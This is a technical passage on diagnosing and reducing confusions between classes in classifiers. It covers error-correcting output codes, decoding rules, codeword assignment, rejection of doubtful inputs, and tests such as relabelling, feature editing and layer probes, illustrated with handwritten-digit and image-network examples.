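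Ruda and colleagues also decoded the brightness from only the cell centred on the square. They compared this with decoding the cell's whole group as if its cells were independent. On average, the single cell did better in 83% of repeated comparisons in moonlight and 50% in daylight. If neighbouring cells fire together, a decoder that assumes independence treats each one as separate evidence of a large drop in brightness, even though much of their activity may come from the same noise.

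The benefit of accounting for correlations depended on the type of cell. In another type, with weaker correlations, it was only 3% in daylight and 4% in moonlight. The estimates also depend on fitted models of the cells, which explained just under 60% of the variation in firing rates. The experiment measures how much a decoder loses by ignoring correlations, so it does not show that the cells would carry less information without them. In the paper's simulations, strong correlations sometimes limited even the decoder that accounted for them.

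The effect of shuffling also depends on the decoder. *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* studied neurons in the brain area that processes whisker touch. Shuffling improved performance by an average of 44% for a decoder that simply pooled the neurons' responses, but had no systematic effect on the best linear decoder. Pooling keeps the positive shared variation, whereas well-chosen weights can cancel some of it. A large effect of shuffling on a simple decoder may therefore reflect its weights more than the units.

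### Neurons that are uninformative alone

Neurons that seem uninformative on their own can contribute information to a group, though the evidence is mixed. Panniello, Gillon and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons while mice learned to tell two positions of a pole apart with their whiskers. Early in training, when a decoder used one neuron at a time, it could identify the position better than chance for only 16% of the neurons. Groups of the remaining neurons still carried information about the position, and larger groups tended to carry more.

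Adding all of these remaining neurons to an informative one helped less. The typical gain was close to zero, and the decoder got worse for about half of the informative neurons. Extra inputs give a decoder more weights to fit, which can reduce accuracy by more than weak evidence increases it.

Many of the neurons that fail the test individually probably have a small d′ that the test misses, so they may contribute only because their weak evidence adds up. In support of this explanation, Panniello and colleagues found that correlations had a much smaller effect than the overall changes during learning.

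*Correlated variability modifies working memory fidelity in primate prefrontal neuronal ensembles* (2017) gives a better example of cancelling. The groups of neurons found to best represent what an animal was holding in memory often included neurons that were poorly selective for the memory but improved the group's representation by changing the structure of its shared variation.

Units in a classifier may be worth keeping even if their profiles look the same for both classes. With enough images, it is easy to check whether including them improves the linear rule.

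### The smallest set of units that separates every pair

A problem related to separating one pair of classes is to find the smallest set of units that gives every class a different pattern. A set separates all the classes if, for each pair, it contains at least one unit in which the two codewords differ.

If a list contains only one unit, that unit has to stay. In the six-unit code of Dietterich and Bakiri, this settles the matter:

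| Unit | Pairs that only this unit separates |
|---|---|
| Vertical line | none |
| Horizontal line | 1 and 4 |
| Diagonal line | 0 and 9, 8 and 9 |
| Closed curve | 7 and 9 |
| Curve open to left | 4 and 5 |
| Curve open to right | 6 and 9 |

Five units are necessary, and together they separate every pair of classes except 0 and 8, which have the same codeword even when all the units are used. The vertical-line unit can be removed without merging any classes.

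Removing the vertical-line unit still leaves some pairs of classes separated by fewer units. The codewords for 3 and 5, for example, differ in the vertical-line and horizontal-line units, so without the vertical-line unit they differ only in the horizontal-line unit. The number of pairs that differ in a single unit rises from six to twelve.

How much this matters depends on the decoder. Under hard decoding with ties split evenly, a distance of two is no better than a distance of one, although a tie does show that the answer is uncertain. Soft decoding makes better use of an extra unit. If each unit errs on 10% of threes and fives and the two vary independently, using both reduces the error rate to 3.5%. The benefit would be smaller if the units tend to err together, as units with such similar columns probably do.

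The smallest set of units that distinguishes every class can still separate some pairs poorly. In the 15-unit code that Dietterich and Bakiri give for the same digits, the first, second, third and tenth units are enough to give each digit a different pattern. Three units would be too few, because they have only eight patterns. But with only those four units, 0 and 4 differ in a single position. The other eleven help to keep every two codewords at least seven positions apart.

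For small codes, a computer can try every set of units. Six units form 63 non-empty sets and 15 units form 32,767, but 50 units form more than 10¹⁵. Guyon and Elisseeff note that the general problem of choosing the best subset of variables is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They describe two common shortcuts. Forward selection adds the most useful unit at each step, while backward elimination starts with all the units and removes the least useful one at each step.

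In the six-unit code, forward selection can start with the diagonal-line unit, which separates 24 of the 45 pairs. The closed-curve unit separates another 12, the horizontal-line unit 5, the unit for a curve open to the left 2, and the unit for a curve open to the right 1. These five units leave only the pair 0 and 8 unseparated, and they are the smallest set that does so. In other codes, forward selection may not find the smallest set, because a unit chosen early can become unnecessary once later units are added.

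For trained units, requiring a minimum accuracy for each pair of classes makes more sense than requiring only that their codewords differ. An accuracy of 95%, for instance, requires a d′ of about 3.3. One can then search for the smallest set of units that meets the requirement for every pair, and check the final choice on fresh images because the search favours sets that did well by chance. A set that passes can still do worse with a decoder that has to choose among all ten digits at once.

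Forward selection can miss units that are useful only together. In the XOR example, neither unit improves accuracy on its own, so the search may never pick either. Backward elimination with a nonlinear rule would keep both, because removing one reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%. But it must first fit a rule to all the units, which takes more images.

Testing random sets of units can overstate how many are needed to separate a pair of classes. Panzeri and colleagues describe studies in which a small, highly informative subset of neurons carried almost all of the information. The average information in randomly chosen groups still rose steadily with group size, because larger groups were more likely to include that subset.

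## Reducing a confusion by changing the decoder or the code

Changing the decoder is the easiest way to reduce a confusion, because it needs only the stored activities of the readout units and doesn't change the network. Changing the code matrix requires retraining the readout units, and often the layers before them, so it makes sense to try the decoder first.

### Four decoders on one output

Suppose an image produces activities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1 in the six units of the digit code. The units for a diagonal line and a closed curve are close to 1, while those for a horizontal line and a curve open to the left are barely above one half.

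Hamming decoding rounds these activities to 011110. That string differs from the codeword for 2 in one position and from the codeword for 9 in two, so the answer is 2. Rounding treats 0.6 and 0.95 as equally good evidence.

Dietterich and Bakiri kept the graded activities and picked the codeword with the smallest L1 distance, which adds up the differences between each activity b_j and its target w_j:

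Σ_j |b_j − w_j|.

| Digit | Hamming distance | L1 distance | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.05 | 4.33 |
| 9 | 2 | 1.55 | 2.20 |
| 0, 6 and 8 | 3 | 2.35 | 4.40 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.45 | 5.14 |

The other four digits have L1 distances above 3. By this measure, the answer is 9, because one activity of 0.95 outweighs two of 0.6. For activities between 0 and 1, the L1 distance always gives the same class as the straight-line distance. This is because changing the target of a unit with activity b from 0 to 1 adds 1 − 2b to both the L1 distance and the squared distance.

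The last column of the table comes from loss-based decoding, which Allwein, Schapire and Singer (2000) introduced as a general method in *Reducing Multiclass to Binary*. For each class, the decoder adds up the losses the units would incur if that class were the true one, and picks the class with the smallest total. The loss should be the one that training minimized. If the activities are probabilities, a common choice is the log loss, which is −ln b for a target of 1 and −ln(1 − b) for a target of 0. In the example, the decoder also picks 9. If the units' errors are independent and their activities are accurate probabilities, the output favours 9 over 2 by about 8 to 1.

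L1 and log loss can disagree too. If the two activities of 0.6 rise to 0.8 and the 0.95 rises to 0.99, the L1 distance is 1.69 for 2 and 1.91 for 9, so the L1 answer goes back to 2. The log loss is 5.37 for 2 and 3.55 for 9, so it still gives 9. A single unit can add at most 1 to an L1 distance, but it can add any amount to a log loss.

The exponential loss penalizes large conflicting outputs even more heavily. Allwein and colleagues give an example with four classes and seven units, whose outputs can be any positive or negative number. Hamming decoding picks a class that conflicts with only one unit, but that unit's output is −12, which gives the class a total loss of about 163,000. The class with the smallest loss, 5.4, conflicts with two units, whose outputs are 0.5 and −1. Penalizing large conflicts this heavily helps if extreme outputs are nearly always right, but a unit that is sometimes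 wrong by a wide margin can outweigh all the others.

Allwein and colleagues compared the decoders on 13 data sets, and loss-based decoding was almost always at least as good as Hamming decoding. The table gives some of their error rates for digits written with a pen on a tablet. The random code has 34 units. AdaBoost builds each unit from many simple rules, and a support-vector machine fits a boundary with a wide margin between the two groups of classes.

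| Code | Learning method | Hamming decoding | Loss-based decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-per-class | AdaBoost | 8.9% | 4.6% |
| Random | AdaBoost | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| One-per-class | Support-vector machine | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Random | Support-vector machine | 2.5% | 2.1% |

The one-per-class code gains more from graded decoding, probably because rounding often leaves it with no active unit or several, which creates ties. In a long code, the other units can outweigh a few uncertain ones even after rounding. The choice of loss hardly matters for the one-per-class code, because any loss that falls as a unit's output moves towards its target selects the class with the most active unit.

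Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, found that the choice between graded decoders matters less. They trained readout units on features from an image network, using codes in which each unit stands for two classes. With 6 to 16 classes, the error rates of L1 and log-loss decoding differed by at most half a percentage point. Someone who already uses graded activities would therefore probably gain little by switching to another fixed rule.

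The fourth option is a learned linear readout, which fits its own weights to the units. In the six-unit code, L1 decoding chooses 2 over 9 if

b_horizontal + b_left − b_closed > 0.5.

In the example, the total is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.95 = 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the answer is 9. A learned readout replaces the weights of 1, 1 and −1 and the threshold with values that work well on labelled images. Suppose the closed-curve unit often responds to twos, because some people draw a loop at the foot of a 2, and the fit changes its weight from −1 to −0.25. The image's total is now 0.96. If the threshold is set halfway between the totals for the two codewords, at 0.875, the answer is 2.

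A learned readout can also cancel shared variation, which a fixed decoder does only by luck. But it needs more data, because it has 70 parameters to fit for ten digits and six units, and 160 for 15 units. It should be fitted on images the network did not train on, because activities on training images are usually closer to their targets than activities on new images. Shifting a threshold can easily move errors from one direction of a confusion to the other without making the two classes any easier to separate.

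Learning the readout does not guarantee an advantage. Kumoi and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear classifier, with one output per class, directly on the features. It had a higher error rate than the coded units with log-loss decoding in 136 of 150 comparisons, by 1.1 percentage points on average. This classifier reads the features rather than the units, so the result is only indirect evidence. The coded units may have done better because each one squashes its output, which makes their combined score a nonlinear function of the features.

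### Rejecting doubtful inputs

If a confusion persists with every decoder, the classifier can still pass doubtful images to a person. Dietterich and Bakiri mention handwritten postal codes, where a machine can route the clear envelopes and a clerk can read the rest. They measure confidence as the gap between the L1 distances to the second-nearest and the nearest codeword. In the example above, the gap is 2.05 − 1.55 = 0.50.

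To choose a threshold, one can raise it from zero on a set of labelled images and plot accuracy on the images kept against the share rejected. Suppose a classifier gets 60 of 1,000 images wrong, and the 100 images with the smallest gaps include 40 of those errors. Rejecting them reduces the error rate on the other 900 from 6% to 2.2%, but it also sends the clerk 60 images that the classifier read correctly. Where the curve is flat or falls, the gap is a poor guide to accuracy.

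With networks trained on recordings of spoken letters, Dietterich and Bakiri could keep more than half of the test examples without error. On NETtalk's task of turning spelling into sounds, the result depended on the length of the code. Accuracy rose steadily to 100% as the threshold increased with 61 units, but with 159 units it fell again at high rejection rates. The same drop occurred in several other tasks, and Dietterich and Bakiri could not explain it. A code chosen for its accuracy on all inputs may therefore not be the best for a system that rejects many of them.

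A single threshold also treats classes unequally. When all six units of the digit code match their targets, the gap is 2 for the digit 2 but only 1 for the digit 4, because the codewords for 1 and 5 each differ from the codeword for 4 in one position. The gap for 0 and 8 is always zero, so any threshold above zero rejects every image closest to their shared codeword. Separate thresholds for each class avoid the unequal treatment of digits such as 2 and 4. One can also reject an image only when its two nearest codewords belong to the difficult pair, or pass those images to a rule fitted to that pair alone.

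Rejection does little to prevent errors that are far from a tie. If an image of a 4 looks so much like a 9 that most of the units respond as they would to a 9, the output will be much closer to the codeword for 9 than to any other. The typical error in Diehl and Cook's spiking network was of this kind.

### Separating the rows and the columns

A new code can protect against errors that no decoder can correct in the old one. Dietterich and Bakiri's 15-unit digit code can correct any three wrong units because its codewords differ in at least seven positions, while a one-per-class code has a minimum distance of only two and cannot correct any.

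The obvious way to separate 0 from 8 in the six-unit code is to add a unit for a second closed curve, which should be on only for 8. Dietterich and Bakiri point out that designers of meaningful codes often add a unit to distinguish two classes, which leaves them differing in only one position. If the new unit is wrong on 10% of images, about 10% of zeros and eights remain confused.

Three units that group the classes differently would be better than three copies of the new unit. For instance, one could detect a second closed curve (8), one a narrow waist (3 and 8) and one crossing strokes (4 and 8). Three copies would nominally increase the distance to three, but they would learn the same task from the same features and make nearly the same mistakes.

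Units whose columns in the code matrix are similar or opposite make similar mistakes. Dietterich and Bakiri therefore require each column to differ in many positions from every other column and from every other column's complement, in addition to keeping the rows apart.

In *Why Error-Correcting Output Coding Works*, Kong and Dietterich checked this on a code for the 26 letters, using a decision tree for each unit. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, and each result determines the next test. Trees with similar or nearly opposite columns made more errors on the same letters than trees whose columns differed in about half the positions. The overlap was small even for the worst pairs, which is why the code as a whole worked.

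The number of classes limits the number of useful columns. With k classes there are 2ᵏ possible columns, but half are complements of the others, and a column that is the same for all classes does not separate any classes. That leaves 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 useful columns, or three for three classes, 15 for five and 511 for ten. The three columns for three classes are the one-per-class code. With fewer than five classes, it is hard to keep both rows and columns well apart.

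Dietterich and Bakiri used all the columns for problems with up to 7 classes and searched for a good subset when there were 8 to 11. For larger problems, one of their methods starts from random codewords. It repeatedly finds the two closest rows and the two columns that are most alike or most nearly opposite, and changes the four entries where those rows and columns cross.

Random codes are still used. *Improving Generalizability of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2025) uses random codewords twice as long as the number of classes. For ten digits, that gives 20 units and an average distance of ten between codewords. But on average about one of the 45 pairs would differ in five or fewer positions, so the closest pair is worth checking. Allwein and colleagues drew 10,000 random codes for each problem and kept the one with the largest minimum distance.

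### What error-correcting codes gained

Dietterich and Bakiri used NETtalk to compare a meaningful code directly with an error-correcting one. They trained on 1,000 words and tested on 1,000 others, counting a letter as correct only if both its sound and its stress were right. The table gives the percentage of letters correct for networks trained by backpropagation and for decision trees.

| Code | Networks | Decision trees |
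|---|---|---|
| Feature-based, from the original NETtalk | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| One-per-class | 72.9% | 68.6% |
| Error-correcting | 74.9% | 74.3% |

For networks, the first two codes did not differ statistically significantly in accuracy, so the meaningful features brought no measurable benefit. The error-correcting code was significantly more accurate than either. These are overall accuracies, so they do not show which confusions became rarer.

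In networks, the error-correcting code was significantly better than one-per-class on three of five tasks. On printed letters, it helped with smaller training sets but had no advantage with all 16,000 examples. It also needed larger networks. On the spoken letters, the best network had 156 hidden units with the error-correcting code and 78 with one-per-class.

Kong and Dietterich explain the gain as a vote. Every unit whose column separates two classes has to learn the boundary between them. Seven units learn the boundary between 4 and 9 in the 15-unit code, compared with only two in a one-per-class code. If the seven units place the boundary slightly differently, most of them can classify an image near it correctly even when some misclassify it.

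Kong and Dietterich used small artificial problems to test three explanations for why units trained on the same data make different mistakes. In the only explanation that did well, the groups of classes in an error-correcting code have such complicated boundaries that no first question stands out as best, so the choice of question near the root of the tree is almost random. When they fixed the first four levels of every tree, the individual trees became more accurate but made errors on the same inputs more often, and the combined classifier got worse. Adding randomness to one-per-class trees and letting several of them vote worked about as well as the error-correcting code.

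The explanation of the vote also applies to neural networks, but the explanation of the independence does not, because neural networks have no root at which to make a random choice and their readout units usually share a hidden layer. In a later paper, *Error-Correcting Output Coding Corrects Bias and Variance* (1995), Kong and Dietterich argue that the method can also correct systematic mistakes, because each unit solves a different problem. Voting among copies that all solve the same problem mostly averages out random variation.

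Kumoi and colleagues have since worked out how far extra distance can help. They model each unit's output as the correct log-odds plus random noise. They prove that, when the noise is independent, the code's extra error shrinks exponentially as the distance grows, but stays above a fixed level if the distance between the two most probable classes is bounded. Noise common to all units cancels if every codeword has the same number of 1s.

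Noise tied to a class behaves differently. Suppose something about an image makes it resemble a 9. It then pushes every unit that has 9 in its group in the same direction, however many such units there are. If all codewords are d positions apart and have equally many 1s, the code acts like one with an effective distance of

d / (σ₀² + σ_c² d/2),

where σ₀² is the variance of each unit's own noise and σ_c² that of the noise tied to each class. With values of 0.6 and 0.2, the effective distance is 5.4 for d = 7 and 7.1 for d = 15, and it can never exceed 10.

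Their experiments with photographs roughly agree with this. With eight classes, the error above a reference level fell from 4.4 percentage points to 0.07 as the minimum distance rose from 1 to about 38. The improvement levelled off at a distance of about 36 with 12 classes and about 24 with 16. In another test, a code with 2.5 to 4.5 times the distance of another code had an error rate 0.2 percentage points higher. When Kumoi and colleagues estimated the noise in a similar experiment, the longer code's average effective distance was at most 4% greater. The noise model can therefore explain why the extra distance did not help, but it predicted a much larger disadvantage than they measured.

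With many classes, increasing the distance between their codes takes many more units. For 256 classes, a compact code of eight units got 87% of images wrong, while an ordinary classifier with one unit per class got 15.6% wrong. A code with one unit for every pair of classes reduced this to 12.8% but needed 32,640 units.

### Codewords for lookalike classes

After the code matrix is fixed, the designer still has to choose which class gets which codeword. In Dietterich and Bakiri's 15-unit code, the codewords for 0 and 1 differ in all 15 positions, while those for 4 and 9, which look more alike, differ in only seven. Reassigning the codewords could give 4 and 9 the pair that differs in every position, so that all 15 units help to separate them.

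Researchers disagree about whether classes that are hard to separate should get distant codewords. The argument in favor is that these classes need the most protection. Suppose each unit that separates 4 from 9 errs on 15% of images of those digits. If the errors are independent, the confusion rate is about 1.2% with seven such units and 0.06% with 15.

The argument for close codewords is that each extra unit that has to separate 4 from 9 has a harder task than a unit that groups them together, which can ignore the difference between them. The extra units may also give little protection, because images of lookalikes tend to cause errors in several units at once.

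A bound on the errors of Hamming decoding shows both sides of the trade-off. Each misclassified image needs at least ρ/2 wrong units, where ρ is the minimum distance between codewords. With ℓ units that err on an average share e of the training images, the classifier's training error is therefore at most

2ℓe / ρ.

Spreading the codewords raises ρ, which lowers the bound, but harder tasks for the units raise e. With ten digits, the bound is 4.3e for the 15-unit code and 10e for a one-per-class code. The one-per-class code can still do better if its units make less than half as many errors. Allwein and colleagues found that, on pen-written digits, the random code did worse than one-per-class with AdaBoost's simple rules but better with support-vector machines. The simple rules may have been too weak to learn random groups of digits.

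Dietterich and Bakiri tested whether it matters which class gets which codeword by randomly assigning the codewords of a 61-unit code to NETtalk's phonemes five times. With decision trees, accuracy ranged only from 73.3% to 73.8%, and the differences were not significant. For many years, researchers mostly assigned codewords arbitrarily.

Evron, Onn and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes*, tested all 10! (about 3.6 million) assignments of codewords to classes for problems with ten classes. They trained one unit for each of the 512 ways to split ten classes into two groups, counting the split that leaves one group empty, and assembled every classifier from those units.

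With an eight-unit code on MNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy was about 77% for the worst assignment of codewords to classes and about 88.5% for the best. Evron and colleagues then measured how well the distances between codewords matched the distances between classes, which they took from the confusion matrix of a one-per-class classifier. On a set of small photographs, accuracy was about 32.5% when similar classes had similar codewords, 29% on average and 25.5% when similar classes had distant codewords. Most of the variation in accuracy on the digits came from the difficulty of the units' tasks, since the units' average training loss explained 78% of it.

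Both results can be right. The 1995 test showed that arbitrary assignments gave similar results, but five random assignments have only a 5% chance of including one of the best 1%, so a carefully chosen one might still do better. In a problem with 12,000 classes, Evron and colleagues used a simple method to match similar classes to similar codewords. The match was more than 900 standard deviations better than that of the average random assignment, so random trials would never find one as good.

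The codes also differed. The distance between two random codewords of length L averages L/2, with a standard deviation of √L/2. The standard deviation is 35% of the average for eight units but only 13% for 61. The codewords of a long random code are therefore all about equally far apart, so it matters less which class gets which codeword. If every distance is the same, as in a one-per-class code, no assignment can give similar classes closer codewords. Evron and colleagues found little variation for such a code with 15 units.

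Flexible learning methods may also reduce the effect, because they can learn awkward groups. Evron and colleagues used linear classifiers and decision trees on small problems, and linear classifiers on large ones. *Beyond one-hot encoding?* tested the idea in a deep network that labels 108 structures in brain scans, giving close codewords to structures that touch each other. The score for overlap with the correct labels was 72.4 out of 100, not significantly better than the 71.9 for a random assignment. One output per class scored 82.4, well ahead of every compact code. Soft decoding raised the score of the random assignment only to 73.8, so rounding was not the main problem. The paper attributes the problem to inconsistent decisions by the separate units near the edges of structures.

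The evidence therefore supports giving lookalike classes close codewords when the code is short, the units are simple and the goal is overall accuracy. But Evron and colleagues did not report how often the lookalikes themselves were confused, and closer codewords could make that confusion more common while reducing other errors. If the goal is to reduce one especially harmful confusion, I expect distant codewords for that pair to be worth trying, provided the units' errors on it are fairly independent. Researchers who want classifiers to withstand deliberately misleading inputs also tend to prefer distant codewords, and Evron and colleagues leave open whether their finding holds for such inputs.

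### Checking the repair

A repair can reduce one confusion and increase others. Suppose a classifier labels 12 of 100 fours as 9, two as 1 and two as 5. After a change to the decoder, it labels four of them as 9, seven as 1 and five as 5. The confusion with 9 has fallen by two-thirds, but the classifier still gets 84 fours right. The confusion matrix's column for 4 needs checking too, because a decoder that outputs 4 more readily will mislabel more nines as 4.

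The best way to test a repair is to run the old and new versions on the same fresh images and count how many each gets right that the other gets wrong. If the repair fixes 30 images and breaks 12, the difference is 18. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce differences with a standard deviation of about √42, or 6.5, so the improvement is probably real. The same count for each pair of classes shows which classes the new errors confuse, though the numbers for most pairs will be small.

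Some repairs aim to make errors less serious rather than less frequent. For NETtalk, confusing the two "th" sounds is less serious than replacing a consonant with a vowel. A common way to measure severity is to arrange the classes in a tree and count the levels from the true class up to the first group that also contains the predicted class. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) proposed averaging this severity over the misclassified images.

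Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, showed that this average can improve just because a classifier makes more mild errors. Suppose m errors have a total severity of D, and a new version makes the same errors plus n others with a total severity of E. Then

(D + E) / (m + n) < D / m whenever E / n < D / m.

For example, 100 errors with an average severity of 3 have a total severity of 300. If a new version makes the same errors plus 50 more of severity 1, the average falls to 350/150, or about 2.3, even though the new version is worse. Averaging severity over all images, with correct answers counted as zero, avoids this problem. In a test of 1,000 images, that average rises from 0.30 to 0.35.

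Karthik and colleagues examined two methods that train networks to make milder errors, using large collections of photographs. At settings that seemed to reduce severity, the methods mostly added mild errors, and the number of severe ones hardly changed. Codes that place similar classes close together could have the same effect, since a wrong unit then tends to lead to a similar class. Counting the errors at each level of severity before and after a repair would show whether it had this effect.

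Karthik and colleagues recommend an older remedy that changes only the decision rule. Given the probability p_j of each class and the cost C_kj of answering k when the truth is j, the classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected cost,

Σ_j C_kj p_j.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for a 4, 0.35 for a 1 and 0.25 for a 7. Confusing 1 with 7 has a loss of 1, and confusing either with 4 has a loss of 2. The expected loss is 1.20 for answering 4, 1.05 for 1 and 1.15 for 7. The rule that minimizes expected loss therefore outputs 1, although 4 is more likely. This rule makes a few more errors, but the total loss is lower.

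Karthik and colleagues prove that if the costs come from a tree, the rule never changes an answer whose probability is above one half. In the six-unit example, converting the log losses to probabilities gives 9 a probability of 66%, so the answer would stay 9 whatever the tree. But that figure assumes the units' errors are independent. If the units tend to err together, the true probability may well be below one half, and the rule can then miss cases where a safer answer exists.

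## Finding whether the units, the features or the data cause a confusion

A repair can reduce a confusion without showing what caused it. For example, moving the codewords for 4 and 9 further apart may reduce errors caused by untidy handwriting, because more units then help distinguish the two digits. Finding the cause requires tests that change one thing at a time.

It makes sense to check the images first and the readout last, because a fault in the data looks like a fault in every later stage. If a tenth of the fours in a test set have the wrong label, no probe or readout can score well on them, and someone who checks the readout units first will blame them for the errors.

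| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| People relabel the images | They disagree with each other or with the labels | Ambiguous images or wrong labels |
| Edit a suspected feature | The answer changes as predicted | The classifier relies on that feature |
| Train a linear probe on the last features | The probe separates the pair well | The readout units, the code or the decoder |
| Train probes on earlier layers too | Only an earlier probe separates the pair | Later layers lose the difference |
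| Train a new readout on the same features | The confusion disappears | The old units, code or decoder |
| Silence units singly and in groups | Only silencing a group removes the confusion | Several units produce it together |

### Having people relabel the images

Suppose a classifier reads 12 of 100 images labeled as fours as nines. Several people label those 12 images without seeing the original labels. The 12 are mixed with fours and nines that the classifier read correctly, to measure how often people disagree about ordinary fours and nines. If most of the people label seven of the 12 as nines, ambiguous handwriting or wrong labels probably explain those seven errors, and only the other five need another explanation.

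In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) present GRAPHIC, a method that draws a network's confusions as a graph. For the image network ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the graph showed strong links between the classes man, woman, boy, girl and baby. They therefore ran a relabelling test, asking 31 people aged 21 to 66 to label photographs from these five classes. Each person answered 500 questions, and about a third of the images were repeats.

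The participants confused boys, girls and babies with each other, as the network did, though they made fewer errors overall. They also gave a repeated image a different label 17% of the time. Careless clicks explain little of this inconsistency, because participants found at most two per 100 of their own answers, and a 2% rate would make two answers differ only about 4% of the time. For one photograph of a boy, 42% of participants chose the correct label the first time and 61% the second, and 71% changed their answer.

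This is good evidence that some of the images are ambiguous, and no clear age separates a baby from a boy or a girl. It is weaker evidence that ambiguity causes the network's errors. Similar totals for each class don't show that people and the network got the same photographs wrong, and the network's additional errors need another explanation. People and the network also confused women and girls differently. The network made the mistake in both directions, while people often took girls for women but much more rarely took women for girls. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise women by their bikinis, which appear in many of the photographs, and so misclassify women in other clothes. This is still a guess, but editing the clothing in the photographs would test it.

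Sometimes the class definitions overlap, so that even a perfect photograph has two reasonable labels. Fröhlich and colleagues also studied Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A small vision transformer often labelled convertibles as sports cars, and many of the photographs in the sports car class do show convertibles. It also confused tabby cats with Egyptian cats, but neither with Persian cats. Tabby is a coat pattern, and many of the Egyptian cats have it. These overlaps are convincing as faults in the data because anyone can check them by looking at the photographs. A relabelling test could show how many of the errors they cause.

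Relabelling a whole test set is slow, so it helps to find the most suspicious images first. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) presents a tool that plots images by the activity they produce in each layer. An image that lands among those of another class may have the wrong label, or the network may be misreading it, so a person still has to look at it.

### Editing the suspected feature

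If people find the images clear, the next step is to change the feature that seems responsible. To test whether a missing loop causes the six-unit code to classify a 9 as a 7, one can erase part of the loop from a clear 9. If it does, the closed-curve unit should switch off and the answer should change to 7. Erasing the same number of pixels from the stem is a useful control, because any damage to an image may change the answer.

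ResNet-50 often confused maple trees with oaks. Fröhlich and colleagues noticed that the photographs of maples often showed red or yellow leaves, while most of the oaks were green. They recoloured five images of each tree by hand:

| Images | New colour | Effect on the network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 autumn maples | Green | Two changed to oak and one to willow |
| 2 green maples | Autumn colours | One changed from oak to maple; the other stayed maple, with its probability rising from 14.6% to 15.7% |
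| 5 oaks | Autumn colours | Two changed to maple; the other three stayed oak, with a higher probability of maple |

Six of the ten answers changed, and all ten images moved in the expected direction. If recolouring were equally likely to move each image either way, all ten would move in the expected direction about once in 1,000 tries. This is strong evidence that leaf colour affects the network's answers for these images.

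It doesn't show how much of the confusion is due to colour. Recolouring every misread maple and counting how many the network then gets right would measure that. Editing by hand can also change contrast and texture, so a similar edit to something irrelevant, such as the sky, would serve as a control. The cause is probably the data, because colour was a useful shortcut in the training photographs. If so, adding green maples and autumn oaks would be a better remedy than changing the readout.

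Context can also cause a confusion between classes that look nothing alike. A linear probe on the second of ResNet-50's four blocks often mistook flatfish for men, but not men for flatfish. Many flatfish photographs show an angler holding up the catch, while few photographs of men are likely to include a flatfish. This could explain why the errors go only one way, which a resemblance between the two classes would not explain.

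The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for leaf colour, because it rests on looking at the photographs. Other researchers had already noticed the anglers, which supports the claim about the data but not the claim about the network. Cropping the anglers out would test the cause directly. If they are responsible, most of the errors should disappear. The link was clearest in an early block, so the full network may make this mistake less often than the probe does.

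### Probing the layers

An ordinary confusion matrix covers only the network's final answers. GRAPHIC produces one for each of several layers by training a linear probe on that layer's activities. Fröhlich and colleagues trained each probe on 80% of the training images and tested it on the other 20% and on a separate validation set. They probed all four blocks of ResNet-50 and five of the transformer's 12 layers, and repeated this as the networks trained.

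They then read each matrix as a directed graph. The arrow from class i to class j has strength C_ij, the share of class i that the probe assigns to class j. They leave out the diagonal, so the strengths of the arrows leaving a class add up to its error rate. The arrows entering a class show how often the probe wrongly predicts it. Keeping the direction makes one-way confusions visible, such as the one between flatfish and men.

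To find groups of classes, GRAPHIC looks for the grouping with the highest modularity,

Q = (1/t) Σ (C_ij − out_i in_j / t),

where the sum covers pairs of classes in the same group, out_i and in_j are the total strengths of the arrows leaving i and arriving at j, and t is the total strength of all arrows. The subtracted term is the strength one would expect by chance. It keeps a class from joining a group merely because it attracts errors from everywhere.

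As ResNet-50 learned, its confusions formed groups such as trees, people and animals. The confusions matched CIFAR-100's 20 official categories poorly, partly because mammals are split across several of those categories. A simple division into natural and man-made things matched the confusions much better, while random groups of the same sizes did not match them at all.

A probe's training labels determine what it can show. A probe trained on the true labels measures how well a linear rule can separate the classes in a layer, while one trained on the network's predictions, including its mistakes, measures how far the layer already determines those predictions. Fröhlich and colleagues used the second kind for most of their graphs, including the one with the flatfish. Only the first kind can reveal a difference that the features contain but the network does not use, because the second kind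 is trained to reproduce the network's errors.

Suppose a network misclassifies 12% of fours as nines. If a linear probe trained on true labels makes this error on only 2% of new fours using the final-layer features, and does no worse than the network on nines, the readout is probably causing the confusion. If the probe's error rate on fours is still 12% with those features but only 3% with features from an earlier layer, the later layers have made the two digits harder to separate linearly. If probes fail at every layer, the difference may be missing from the images or present in a form that a linear probe cannot use.

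A failed linear probe does not prove that an early layer of the transformer has lost the differences between classes. Early in training, the classes became easier to separate linearly in every layer that Fröhlich and colleagues probed. Later, they became harder to separate in the early layers but kept getting easier to separate in the later ones. The same thing happened in versions with four and eight layers, and on Tiny ImageNet. Since the later layers receive their information through the early ones, the early layers must still have carried the differences. ResNet-50 showed no such decline, so a probe on its early blocks is easier to interpret.

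### Replacing the readout

Another way to separate faults in the features from faults in the readout is to keep the features fixed and train a new readout on them. The new readout might have one unit per class or use a different code matrix. If 4 and 5 stay confused with every new readout, the features are the more likely cause.

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) did something similar using CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. It studied a ResNet18 network that sorted photographs into ten classes with 97% accuracy. The network's encoder turns a photograph into 512 features, and its head, a single linear layer, turns the features into class scores.

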